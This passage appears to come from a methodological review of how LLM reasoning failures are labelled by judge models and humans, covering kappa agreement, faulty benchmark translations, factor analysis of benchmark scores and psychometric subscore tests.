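For every solution, the judge looked separately for evidence of collapse and of "reasoning drift", in which the early steps are right but a later one introduces an error that spreads. It also looked for malformed output on problems that required a special format. A program then checked the categories in order, starting with collapse, and gave each failure the label of the first category with any evidence. Failures with no evidence for any category went into a remainder.

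Half of the failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift together. This is unsurprising given the definitions, since a model that writes down the factor of 0.85 and later leaves it out has both dropped something it identified and gone wrong after a good start.

When collapse was tested first, it was the most common failure in all 12 models. When Beesetty tested for drift first and changed nothing else, drift became the most common failure in 11 of them. Across the six test orders that can affect the result, collapse made up between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures.

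The order also changes how the models compare. When collapse comes first, it accounts for 62.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures, the second-lowest share of the 12 models. When drift comes first, collapse still accounts for 51.6%, the highest share, because few of Claude's failures had evidence for both categories. Neural-Chat 7B, a weak open model, has the highest share when collapse comes first, at 90.2%, but at most 26.1% when drift does. Someone using these profiles to decide which model most needs help with dropped conditions would reach opposite conclusions depending on the order. Claude's low overlap is hard to interpret because Claude was judging its own solutions.

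Keeping all the labels avoids the problem, because the figures then don't depend on any order. About 26% of the failures showed only collapse, 15% only drift, 49% both and 9% neither. These figures show that the judge could rarely tell the two categories apart.

How often categories overlap also depends on what the rater has to do. In *KLEAR*, the Korean study of knowledge and its application, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 5,808 wrong answers to existing exam questions. It could assign each answer several of 13 failure types, ranked by their influence on the error, but it assigned only one type to 85% of the answers. Beesetty's judge had to consider every category for every solution, which probably encouraged it to find more. Similarly, Wang and colleagues suggest in their study of medical calculations that people tend to settle on the most obvious error, while the judge model considers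 each category in turn.

A single label can still be useful if the rule for choosing it has a clear purpose. For example, the EngTrace experts choose the most fundamental error, which shows what to fix first but not how often each error occurs.

### The same judge with different instructions

The kappa of 0.093 may be low because the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or because the judge applied it in an unusual way. To find out which, Beesetty asked a different native speaker of each language to rate the 142 wrong solutions again, without seeing the earlier labels. These second raters marked 21 solutions "unclear". On the other 121, they agreed with the first raters 83.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.659. On the same 121, the judge's kappa was 0.074 with the first raters and 0.094 with the second.

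So people could apply the category fairly consistently. Asking more judge models instead of more people would have been misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the same prompt as the original judge, agreed moderately well with that judge (kappa 0.333) but hardly at all with the humans (0.064 and 0.090). Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the humans slightly less often than chance.

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the humans' instructions, word for word. It answered "unclear" for some solutions, which left 106 for comparison. On these, its kappa with the second group of humans was 0.636, close to the 0.659 between the two groups. With the original instructions, its kappa on the same 106 solutions was 0.147. It also labelled 44% of them as collapses, much like the humans. The kappa between the two versions of the judge was only 0.197, although they were the same model.

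The two sets of instructions differed in four ways:

- The original prompt counted parts of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the humans' definition covered only parts it had noticed.
- The original prompt asked for evidence of every failure type, while the humans answered one yes-or-no question about solutions they had already judged wrong.
- The humans saw an example of a collapse, in which a model worked out a quantity and then left it out of the last step. The original prompt had no example.
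- The original prompt told the judge to grade against the reference answer.

Any of these could matter, and the experiment changed them all at once. The wording "noticed or invented" seems especially likely to have raised the count, because it also covers models that add a false condition.

The example, which both groups saw, may also have increased the agreement between humans. It shows a very clear case and may have led everyone to read the definition in the same narrow way. The kappa of 0.659 therefore applies to this definition with this example, and reviewers given a different example might agree less. That figure also excludes the unclear solutions. Counting those as "not collapse" barely changes the kappa (0.650), but counting them as "collapse" lowers it to 0.467.

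### When the question itself is faulty

Over all 142 solutions, the judge found 1.81 times as many collapses as the humans. Beesetty found that many of the solutions behind this gap came from one set of two problems, on which the judge found 4.18 times as many. On everything else, the ratio was only 1.17, so the overall ratio overstates any general bias the judge had towards the category.

In one of the two problems, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", 702 puppies in all. The question asks what percentage of a larger group of 900 has spots. The answer is 89%, or 801 of the 900, including Ibrahim's 702. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so a model that reads them correctly counts only the other 99 and answers 11%, which doesn't match the answer key. In these two languages, all 12 models scored zero on both problems.

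The judge labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions in the sample as collapses, while the two groups of humans labelled 4 and 8. One reviewer identified the cause: the model treated the puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned." The judge had the same translated question but was instructed to grade against the reference answer. Compared with that answer, the model's solution seemed to notice the 702 puppies and then mishandle them.

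An automatic check would not have found this fault easily. Beesetty found other mistakes by comparing the numbers in each translation. In a Chinese problem about apartments, for example, "eight vacant in each complex" had become "all vacant", which changed the answer from 40 to 500. But the puppy problem has the same numbers in every language, and only a description is missing.

The faulty questions explain much of why the judge labelled more solutions as collapses than the humans did, but not why agreement was low. Without the set that contained those questions, the judge labelled 56.5% of the remaining 85 solutions as collapses and the humans 48.2%, but the kappa was only 0.180. Two raters can therefore produce similar totals while often choosing different solutions. Such totals may be good enough for a rough profile, but not for selecting training examples, because many of the selected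 solutions would not contain the failure.

The study has several other limits. Each language had only one reviewer in each round, so the study can't separate a reviewer's strictness from a real difference between languages. In Swahili, the judge found collapses in 82% of the wrong solutions and the reviewer in 18%. Beesetty reviewed the Telugu solutions himself in the first round. Of the 142 solutions, 52 were in Bengali or Telugu, and those 52 all came from the same two problems. He chose the sample partly by the judge's labels, so its rates do not apply to the whole benchmark. He tested only one category and one judge prompt, on school-level problems, and he regards the wider lesson about failure taxonomies as a hypothesis.

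### Agreement in other studies

Other studies report figures between these extremes, but they measure different things. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) sorted solutions from compressed models into six categories. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 17 overlapping error labels for agents, such as "reasoning error" and "faulty verification". *LearnOpt* (Bose and Thomas, 2026) labelled the skill needed for each question in NEET, India's entrance exam for medical schools. *KLEAR* also includes ratings of how hard it is to apply the knowledge each question requires. *LearnOpt* and *KLEAR* therefore show how well raters agree on what a question demands, not on a model's errors.

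| Study | What the raters judged | Raters | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beesetty | Collapse or not, 121 failures | Two groups of humans | 83.5% | 0.659 |
| Wang and colleagues | Formula right or wrong, 46 solutions | Two medical experts | 84.8% | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | 17 error labels, 42 traces | Two humans | 86.8% | 0.472 |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same | Judge model and each human | 88.0% | 0.538 |
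| Oladri and colleagues | Six categories, 300 solutions | Two humans | 93.0% | 0.906 |
| Bose and Thomas | Required skill, 74 questions | Two small models | 67.6% | 0.510 |
| Kim and colleagues (KLEAR) | Required application, 60 questions | Two humans | 56.7% | 0.60 (weighted) |

The table can't be used as a ranking. Zhou and colleagues' human raters agreed more often than Beesetty's but had a much lower kappa. The KLEAR raters gave the same label least often but had a higher kappa than three of the other pairs.

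### Why percent agreement and kappa differ

Percent agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often each rater used each label. Suppose the two medical experts each marked about half of the formulas as correct. Chance agreement would be 50%, and their 84.8% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. If each had marked 90% as correct, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only about 0.16. Wang and colleagues do not report these rates, so we can't tell which kappa is closer to the true value. Their judge model agreed with the experts on formulas more often than the experts agreed with each other (90.2% against 84.8%), but the sample has only 46 questions, so the difference amounts to two or three of them.

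Percent agreement can look high simply because errors are rare. In the AlphaDiana study, the raters decided whether each of 17 labels applied to each trace, for a total of 714 decisions. The published figures imply that both humans said yes in about 57 of these, only one said yes in about 94, and both said no in about 563. Most of the 86.8% agreement is therefore agreement that an error was absent. When at least one human saw an error, both saw it only 38% of the time.

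Kappa corrects for this, but Zhou and colleagues calculated a single pooled kappa for all the labels, which can be high because raters agree on which errors are common, even if they don't agree on which traces contain them. If two raters each assigned one label to a random 80% of traces and another to a random 5%, the kappa for each label would be zero. The pooled kappa would be 0.58, because both raters would say yes often to the first label and seldom to the second.

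This could matter a lot for AlphaDiana. In its main analysis of wrong answers, the judge model assigned the three most common labels to 83%, 67% and 58% of them. If each of the other 14 labels applied to between 0% and 10% of answers, raters who assigned labels at random at those rates would get a pooled kappa of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The humans' 0.472 and the judge's 0.538 both fall within that range. The humans labelled a different, much smaller sample, so this doesn't show that their labels were random, but a separate kappa for each label would be needed to show that they weren't.

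A kappa for each category can reveal weak spots in a scheme that looks excellent overall. In the study of compressed models, the two humans agreed perfectly on all four categories for wrong answers. All 21 of their disagreements were about whether the reasoning behind a right answer was complete or "hollow", meaning that it skipped steps or could not be verified. The kappa for the hollow category was 0.723, well below the overall 0.906. The design also raises the overall figure somewhat, because knowing whether the answer is right rules out two or four of the six categories.

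Agreement between judge models using the same scheme varied much more. Oladri and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label 30,000 solutions, then compared two judge passes on a separate sample of 600.

| Category | Solutions | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 227 | 90.3% |
| Right answer, hollow reasoning | 73 | 82.2% |
| Skipped steps | 155 | 80.6% |
| Accepted a false premise | 85 | 38.8% |
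| Carried on after reaching the answer | 13 | 7.7% |
| Early error that spreads | 36 | 0% |

The overall agreement of 71.3% does not show these differences. The humans agreed perfectly on the last four categories, but this does not establish that the judge's labels are reliable, since the paper reports no comparison between the humans and the judge. This affects one of its main findings. In Llama 3.2 3B, compression seemed to reduce early errors that spread, from 15.8% of wrong answers to 0.2%, while skipped steps rose from 44% to 78%. Oladri and colleagues sensibly treat the fall as only suggestive, because the judges never agreed on that category.

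The KLEAR study's raters placed each question on a four-level scale. The study measures their agreement with weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between neighbouring levels less than one between opposite ends. This explains how kappa can be 0.60 when exact agreement is 56.7%. Weighted kappa suits an ordered scale, but it would make no sense for a choice between formula, unit and arithmetic errors, which have no natural order.

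Measured agreement also depends on the choice of reference. In another part of the AlphaDiana study, three people and a judge model labelled 60 steps by function, such as planning, reasoning or verification. The judge's average kappa with the individual humans was 0.644, but the same labels had a kappa of 0.868 with the humans' majority label. Taking the majority reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and it removed five steps on which the humans had no majority, probably among the hardest. The average kappa between the humans was only 0.470, so reporting only the 0.868 would make the categories seem much clearer than they are.

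### Where raters draw the line differently

Raters tend to disagree over the same few categories. In the NEET study, the two models agreed well on "elimination" questions, which have a recognisable format such as "which of these is NOT correct". Most of their disagreements involved three other categories: applying a principle, combining several concepts and applying a formula. Nine were between the first two. A question on the energy of a moving charge, for example, could reasonably belong to any of the three, since a student might apply a known principle, combine mechanics with electricity, or put numbers into a formula.

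Bose and Thomas also report a test in which Thomas, who was preparing for the exam himself, labelled ten questions with a simplified scheme that had no category for elimination. He called all ten recall, including five that the model had labelled elimination. To a well-prepared student, checking five statements may feel like recalling five facts. One student's labels for ten questions are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a label can depend on who is solving the problem. The same could be true of a language model that has seen many similar questions in training.

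Clearer instructions might fix one disagreement between raters about medical calculations. Experts and non-experts agreed only 66.6% of the time on whether the calculation step was right, while the two experts agreed with each other 89.1% of the time. But when they labelled error types on the same kind of sample, experts and non-experts agreed 95.7% of the time about arithmetic errors. They may have judged the arithmetic the same way but disagreed about whether a correct sum with a wrong input counts as right.

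The 95.7% also needs some caution. Wang and colleagues say they measured agreement on error types by the overlap between two raters' sets of labels. But all the published figures for experts and non-experts correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 46, which suggests that a solution counted as full agreement when neither rater saw the error. If so, and if arithmetic errors were rare in the sample, high agreement was almost guaranteed.

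### Ways to improve agreement

Better instructions are the easiest remedy, and Beesetty's experiment suggests that they can have a large effect. They should include examples from the difficult boundaries as well as obvious cases, and someone should check the examples. Oladri and colleagues illustrate skipped steps in a wrong answer with a car that travels at 60 mph for 2.5 hours, and they mark the answer of 150 miles as wrong. It is right, so by their own definitions the solution belongs in the hollow category. In their example of an early error that spreads, Oladri and colleagues also mark a total of 48 marbles as wrong, but 48 is correct because Sam has 12 and John has three times as many. Examples like these in a judge's prompt could easily cause the confusion they were meant to prevent.

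Raters also need enough information to agree. Bose and Thomas tried to extend their analysis to the 2025 exam, for which they had only short summaries of the questions. Two models agreed on 30.6% of the labels, compared with 67.6% for a different pair that had the full questions. Bose and Thomas suspect the models were filling in the missing details themselves, and they left that year out of their results.

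Merging categories is another option. Bose and Thomas cite research on medical exam questions in which agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (similar in purpose to kappa), rose from 0.54 to 0.94 when raters used three levels of thinking instead of six. Merging makes the profile less detailed, which matters when the merged categories, such as recall and formula choice, need different remedies.

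Raters should be able to say when a case has no clear answer. In Kim, Jin and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Students’ Cognitive Skills*, teachers checked pupils' handwritten mathematics for skills such as recalling a formula or computing correctly. For each skill they gave a yes or no verdict and separately marked the evidence as "evident" or "vague". With this option, a rater could record a probable unit error on vague evidence for the trace that puts 134 into the creatinine formula without writing any units. Judge models may need help to use such an option well, because the 18 models in the study marked the evidence as "evident" in 58% of the cases that teachers had marked as vague.

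In the same study, three teachers assessed each pupil's work, and the team dropped every topic on which the teachers agreed less than 70% of the time, reducing the set from 796 pieces of work to 639. Removing disputed cases this way, as Zheng and colleagues also did for ProcessBench, makes the answer key more reliable, but the agreement figures then describe only the easier cases. A judge that does well on those cases may do much worse on the traces it evaluates in practice.

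Using one judge makes the labels more uniform, but not necessarily more accurate. In the NEET study, limited access to the first model meant that a second model labelled 136 questions, and it used the categories differently. Most of these questions came from the last two years, so the switch could have looked like a change in the exam. Bose and Thomas relabelled them with the original model. They argue that the remaining mistakes should largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, as long as they are equally common in every period. Comparisons between language models similarly require mistakes to be equally common for every model, which may not be the case. In Beesetty's study, the share of failures that fit more than one category ranged from 11% to 72% across models, so the same labelling rule affected some models far more than others.

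### What a study should report

For each category, a useful report would give the number of solutions that both raters put in it, that only the first did, that only the second did, and that neither did. Readers can use these counts to calculate percent agreement and kappa, and to see whether one rater uses the category more often. The comparison should include at least two humans as well as the judge, all labelling the same solutions. Without the second human, Beesetty would have attributed a problem with the prompt to the category.

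The paper should also include the full instructions, the share of failures with several labels, and the number of cases that raters found unclear or that the team removed. If a rule reduces several labels to one, the team can easily rerun it in a different order and check whether the comparison between models changes. When a judge and humans differ mostly in one direction, I would read the questions they disagree on before calling the difference bias.

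Even perfect agreement among raters would not prove a label is right. If every rater followed an instruction to call an unconverted creatinine value a unit error, they would all agree, even when the model had misremembered the constant in the µmol/L formula. A better test of the label is whether the remedy for that kind of error fixes the failure.

Kim and colleagues tested the failure labels in *KLEAR* by supplying the required knowledge for 702 questions and having two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Solar Open, answer them again. The models corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of the errors that the judge had labelled as incorrect recall. They also corrected 75.9% and 78.9% of the errors labelled as misjudging when a rule applies, though the knowledge should have done little for these if the labels separated the two kinds of failure cleanly. Some of these errors would probably have disappeared on a second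 attempt anyway, and the supplied knowledge may have spelled out when each rule applies. The labels predicted which errors the knowledge would fix only slightly better than the overall correction rate did.

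## Whether the dimensions are separate abilities

Raters can agree perfectly on which failures are unit errors and which are recall errors even if unit handling and recall are the same underlying ability. Whether the two are separate abilities depends on what "separate" means.

### Three meanings of "separate"

Two dimensions differ in definition if a solution can succeed on one and fail on the other. Careful definitions are enough to determine this, without any data. Recall and unit handling differ in this way, since a model can correctly write a formula that takes mg/dL and then put 134 µmol/L into it.

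Failures on two dimensions can also be independent within a problem, as when a model is no more likely to mishandle the units on problems where it has forgotten the formula. Checking this requires scoring every problem on both dimensions.

Finally, two abilities can be separate in that they vary independently across models. For example, models that recall formulas well may be no better than others at handling units. Checking for independence requires many models, but only one score per model on each dimension.

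Two abilities can improve together across models even if their failures are unrelated within each model. Suppose a weak model recalls 50% of formulas and handles 60% of units correctly, while a strong one manages 90% and 95%. Within either model, failing to recall a formula might still not predict a unit error on the same problem. In human testing, too, the data may not match the abilities that experts define. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) describes a test of computer and information skills for which experts defined seven areas of performance. The test-takers' answers revealed only one factor, so the test reports one score.

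### What factor analysis does

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates. It then looks for a small number of unmeasured quantities, called factors, that would produce those correlations. When the factors are uncorrelated, a test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor.

Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor and share nothing else. The correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, so the three correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, here 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average.

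The hard part is deciding how many factors to keep. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much variance it explains, where 1 is the variance of a single test. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which is lenient when there are few models. A table of random numbers for 60 models and 44 tests would produce about 18 factors that pass. Parallel analysis is stricter because it keeps only factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random tables of the same size.

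### One factor or several

Three studies find a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) use scores from the company Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses scores collected from technical reports and other published evaluations.

Other studies find more factors. An early study by Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, including one they called comprehension. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a wide range of language tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) both used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of results for open models.

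| Study | Models | Tests | How the number of factors was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor, 75% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor; the first component has 79% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Kaiser's rule | One component, 90% of all variance |
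| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Parallel analysis | Three factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | Parallel analysis | Five factors; the largest has 72% of the shared variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and a target of 85% of variance | Eight factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six proposed structures | A general factor plus one for each benchmark |

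(A component is much like a factor, but also absorbs variance that belongs to only one test.)

These results conflict less than they seem to. A factor is hard to detect unless several tests depend on it, so a study of five or ten broad benchmarks has little chance of finding a second factor. The two largest studies that found a single factor also share a source, so they aren't independent evidence.

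Maimon and colleagues assume that their eight factors are uncorrelated, so their analysis can't show that the skills vary independently. They do report that the factors stay stable when the set of tasks or models changes, and they describe eight as a practical level of detail, not the one correct number.

The comparison by Hardy and colleagues is the most informative about structure. A general factor plus a factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone. Separate factors without a general one also reached 0.95, but they fitted the correlations between answers less well. So the general factor accounts for what the benchmarks share, and the specific factors improve the predictions. However, a specific factor may reflect a benchmark's format or subject as well as an ability, and many of the 4,000 language models are modified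 copies of a few base models.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The second figure comes from only four models, and by then scores on several of the benchmarks were close to the maximum. When scores are that high, most of the remaining variation is noise, which weakens correlations whatever the underlying abilities are.

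He also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he interprets as specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. But with five benchmarks, an average near −0.25 was almost inevitable, because the component weights them almost equally. After its removal, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, so if one is high, the others must be low on average. Correlations between individual pairs are better evidence. The remaining scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond, two sets of hard problems, correlated at +0.59, though this too comes from just 19 models.

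### The argument that profiles add nothing

A strong general factor seems to make profiles pointless. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Across models, scores on different tests rise and fall together, and one factor explains most of the differences.
2. The dimensions of a profile behave like those tests.
3. The differences that the factor leaves unexplained are too small or too noisy to be useful.
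4. A profile is useful only if it distinguishes models in ways that the total score does not.
5. Therefore a profile adds nothing to the total score.

There is good evidence for a strong general factor, but including a wide range of models makes it look stronger than it is. A table that includes both tiny models and leading ones will show strong correlations because the tiny ones are bad at everything. When Kearns removed the effect of model size, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, his first component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. A similar adjustment by Zhu lowered the first factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points.

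A large general factor remains after adjustment in all three cases. The part that adjustment removes may also reflect real differences in ability, since larger and newer models may be better at most things. The adjusted figures are more relevant for choosing between models of similar size and age, and the unadjusted figures for choosing from the whole market.

Kearns also proposes a statistical model of the scores in which a language model's size influences its ability. He transforms the scores as well, on the assumption that they follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. With both changes, the dominant factor, which had 72% of the shared variance, is replaced by two factors with 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size. But when he used the transformed scores without including size, the two largest factors had 41% and 37%, so the transformation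 accounts for nearly all of the split.

The weakest premise is that dimensions behave like benchmarks, because most benchmarks mix several dimensions. Suppose models differ in each dimension independently and by the same amount, and a benchmark score is the sum of a model's scores in the dimensions it requires. One benchmark requires recall, extraction, derivation and arithmetic, and another requires the same dimensions except with formula choice instead of recall. Their scores correlate at 0.75 because they share three of their four dimensions, even though there is no general ability. The average correlation between benchmarks in Zhu's data is similar, at 0.79.

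Godfrey Thomson made a similar argument about human intelligence in 1916. Krakauer uses Thomson's argument to distinguish a general factor that summarises test results from one that causes them. Correlations between mixed benchmarks are consistent with either kind of factor, so they can't show whether recall and unit handling are one ability.

Scores from separate tasks are better evidence. In the results that Hou and colleagues published for SMART's 22 models, reasoning correlates with reflection and refinement at 0.74 and with arithmetic at 0.62, while arithmetic correlates with reflection and refinement at 0.45. Understanding hardly varied between models. Scores on these dimensions rise together, but less closely than scores on whole benchmarks do. With only 22 models, the true value of the 0.45 correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.73. Some of the association may also come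 from the ability to follow formatting instructions, which all the tasks require.

The variation that the general factor doesn't explain may not be small either. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across models and the factor explains 75% of the variance, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 10 points (20 × √0.25). Nearly half of all pairs of models with the same general level would differ by more than 10 points on that benchmark. On a long benchmark, little of this unexplained variation would be measurement noise.

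Zhu tested whether the remainder is useful by predicting each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work from the other eleven. Three factors predicted better than one, even though parallel analysis supports only one. The error fell by 0.037, on a scale where predicting the average for every model gives an error of about 1. This improvement appeared with linear methods, which predicted best, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. The 96 rows of data also include the same model at several reasoning settings, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that nothing useful remains.

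A single test can also be unrelated to the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on a set of visual pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks. However, they tested at most ten models, and even with ten, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.68.

The premise about usefulness is wrong even if all the others are right. Someone trying to improve one model needs to know why it fails, not how it ranks against other models. Correlations don't depend on the average failure rate in each dimension, so they would be just as high if every model were twice as likely to fail at recall as at arithmetic. In the medical calculation study by Wang and colleagues, a search tool mainly reduced formula errors, while running code mainly reduced arithmetic errors. That difference would matter just as much if models that were good at formulas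 were always good at arithmetic too.

### Whether failures fall on the same problems

SMART also allows a test of independence within a problem, because its four tasks come from the same 2,000 seed problems. If success on each task were independent of success on the others, the share of problems on which a model passes all four would be the product of its four pass rates. For Llama 3.1 8B, multiplying the published scores gives

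0.886 × 0.091 × 0.622 × 0.033 = 0.16%,

but its All-Pass Score is 2.74%. For GPT-5, the product is 58.5% and the All-Pass Score is 61.2%.

The 0.886 should not really be in this product, because it is Llama's average score on the understanding task, not the share of problems on which it reached the required 90. The published scores don't include that share. Leaving understanding out treats every problem as a pass on that dimension, which gives the highest All-Pass Score possible if the dimensions are independent. The table compares this figure with the actual score and with the highest score possible under any pattern of failures, which is the lowest of the other three pass rates.

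| Model | Highest score under independence | Actual score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.8% | 37.3% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 24.9% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.1% | 45.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 61.2% | 66.9% |

GPT-5's small excess disappears, but Llama 3.1 8B's remains. Llama passed reflection and refinement on about 66 problems. If the tasks were independent, it would also have passed the others on about 4 of these problems, but it did so on about 55. This result is uncertain because some other models' All-Pass Scores exceed their possible maximum by as much as 2.8 points, and an error of that size could account for Llama's entire score.

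Llama 3.3 70B gives firmer evidence of dependence. Its actual score is about 18 points above what independence predicts, which means it tended to pass or fail the tasks on the same problems. DeepSeek-V3's score is close to what independence predicts, although it failed often enough for many of its failures to coincide. The missing understanding rate may still hide some dependence. GPT-5's results are weak evidence either way because it passed nearly all the reasoning and arithmetic tasks.

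Failures on different tasks could coincide because SMART mixes primary-school problems with competition problems, even if no single ability lies behind the tasks. Suppose a model passes each of two tasks on 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, and that its failures are independent within each group. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, it passes each task 60% of the time. If its failures were also independent overall, it would pass both tasks on 36% of problems, but it passes both on 45% (the average of 81% and 9%). Comparing only problems of similar difficulty would show how much dependence remains.

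### Whether a subscore predicts better than the total

Educational testing has a direct way to check whether part of a test should have its own score. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005) compares two ways to estimate a person's true subscore, which is the average they would get on many equivalent versions of that part. One uses the observed subscore, and the other uses the total score. The total score also covers other material, but it is less noisy because it includes more questions.

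The comparison uses the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). It measures how much an estimate reduces error compared with predicting the average for everyone, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for a perfect estimate:

PRMSE of the subscore = the subscore's reliability

PRMSE of the total = (correlation between the true subscore and the total score)²

Reliability is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test. A subscore adds value only if it predicts the true subscore more accurately than the total score does, as measured by the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE).

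Sinharay and colleagues apply this to a test for future primary-school teachers that has 30 questions in each of four subjects. For mathematics, the subscore has a PRMSE of 0.85 and the total score has a PRMSE of 0.76, so a separate score is worthwhile. For science, the figures are 0.72 and 0.79, so a candidate's total score is a better guide to their science ability than their science subscore is. The total score is also the better guide for language and social studies.

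In a survey of 25 tests in use, 16 had no subscore that added value. Simulations suggest that to add value, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85, after correcting for noise. In an example with fewer questions, Sinharay and colleagues also found 384 candidates who did well on 10 mathematics questions and badly on 10 science questions. On another 10 questions in each subject, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science.

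Most of these subscores represent subjects, while a profile of reasoning failures is about kinds of error. *Constructing Subscores That Add Validity* reports an encouraging exception, a reading test taken by 625 pupils in which three subscores based on types of wrong answer did add value.

No published study seems to have applied Haberman's test to a language model's profile, although subscores are common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks, records 363 entries that report scores for parts of a task and 91 that do not. The nearest use of the test's statistic, PRMSE, is in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), which uses it to judge how well AI graders estimate pupils' true scores. The study by Arda and colleagues is closer in purpose because it checked whether skill estimates add anything beyond overall accuracy.

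Subscores would pass the test more easily on long profiles than on short ones. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that measurement error becomes tiny in a very long test. If a subscore has a reliability of 0.99, the total predicts the true subscore better only if the two correlate above 0.995. A dimension that correlates with the total at 0.98 would pass, even though few users would notice the difference. For long benchmarks, the size of the gain therefore matters more than whether a subscore passes.

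A short profile may have too few items per dimension to measure each one reliably. Suppose 10 items that require unit handling give a score with a reliability of 0.5, and the total score predicts true unit-handling ability with a PRMSE of 0.7. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, the reliability with n similar items is n / (n + 10). If the total's PRMSE stayed the same, the unit score would need at least 24 items to predict that ability better than the total does.

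Having few models adds further uncertainty, because Haberman's method treats estimated reliabilities and correlations as exact. Sinharay (2019) proposed significance tests to address this. When one judge model marks several dimensions on the same trace, a single misreading can affect all the marks, which violates the usual formulas' assumption that errors in different subscores are unrelated.

Researchers could avoid the shared errors by randomly splitting the problems into two halves. They could then check whether models' unit scores on one half predict their unit scores on the other half better than their total scores do. This requires only existing marks for enough models.

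### Designs that could show separation

The clearest evidence that two dimensions are separate abilities would be a pair of remedies that each improve only one of them. A single shared weakness couldn't easily explain why one remedy improved only recall and another only arithmetic. Wang and colleagues' results with a search tool and code come close to this pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, although the search tool also reduced arithmetic errors somewhat.

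The same experiment didn't separate recall from unit handling, since retrieval also halved unit errors. A better design would give a model either the formula without its units or a table of conversion factors without the formula, and test it on items that need a conversion and items that don't. If the dimensions are separate, the formula should help equally on both kinds of item, apart from the interaction that arises because a correct answer needs every step to be right. The conversion table should help only on items that need a conversion.

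Changes that make a task harder can serve the same purpose. Hou and colleagues added irrelevant information to their problems or changed the numbers, then measured the fall in each dimension in percentage points:

| Model and change | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Reflection and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, irrelevant information | 26.8 | 6.3 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4.1, new numbers | 20.5 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
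| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, irrelevant information | 8.4 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, new numbers | 15.3 | 39.8 | 4.6 |

The paper concludes that irrelevant information mainly harms reasoning and new numbers mainly harm arithmetic. GPT-4.1's scores support this, but adding irrelevant information lowered Claude's reflection score slightly more than its reasoning score. New numbers also lowered both models' reasoning scores by at least 15 points, although a solver program does the arithmetic in the reasoning task. Either the new numbers changed more than the arithmetic, or the task depends on something besides reasoning.

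A calculator replaces the model's own arithmetic, so testing a model with one can show that arithmetic errors are separable from other failures, but not that the model has a separate ability for arithmetic. A stronger test would be to train one copy of a model only on unit conversions and another only on recalling formulas, then test both copies on both dimensions.

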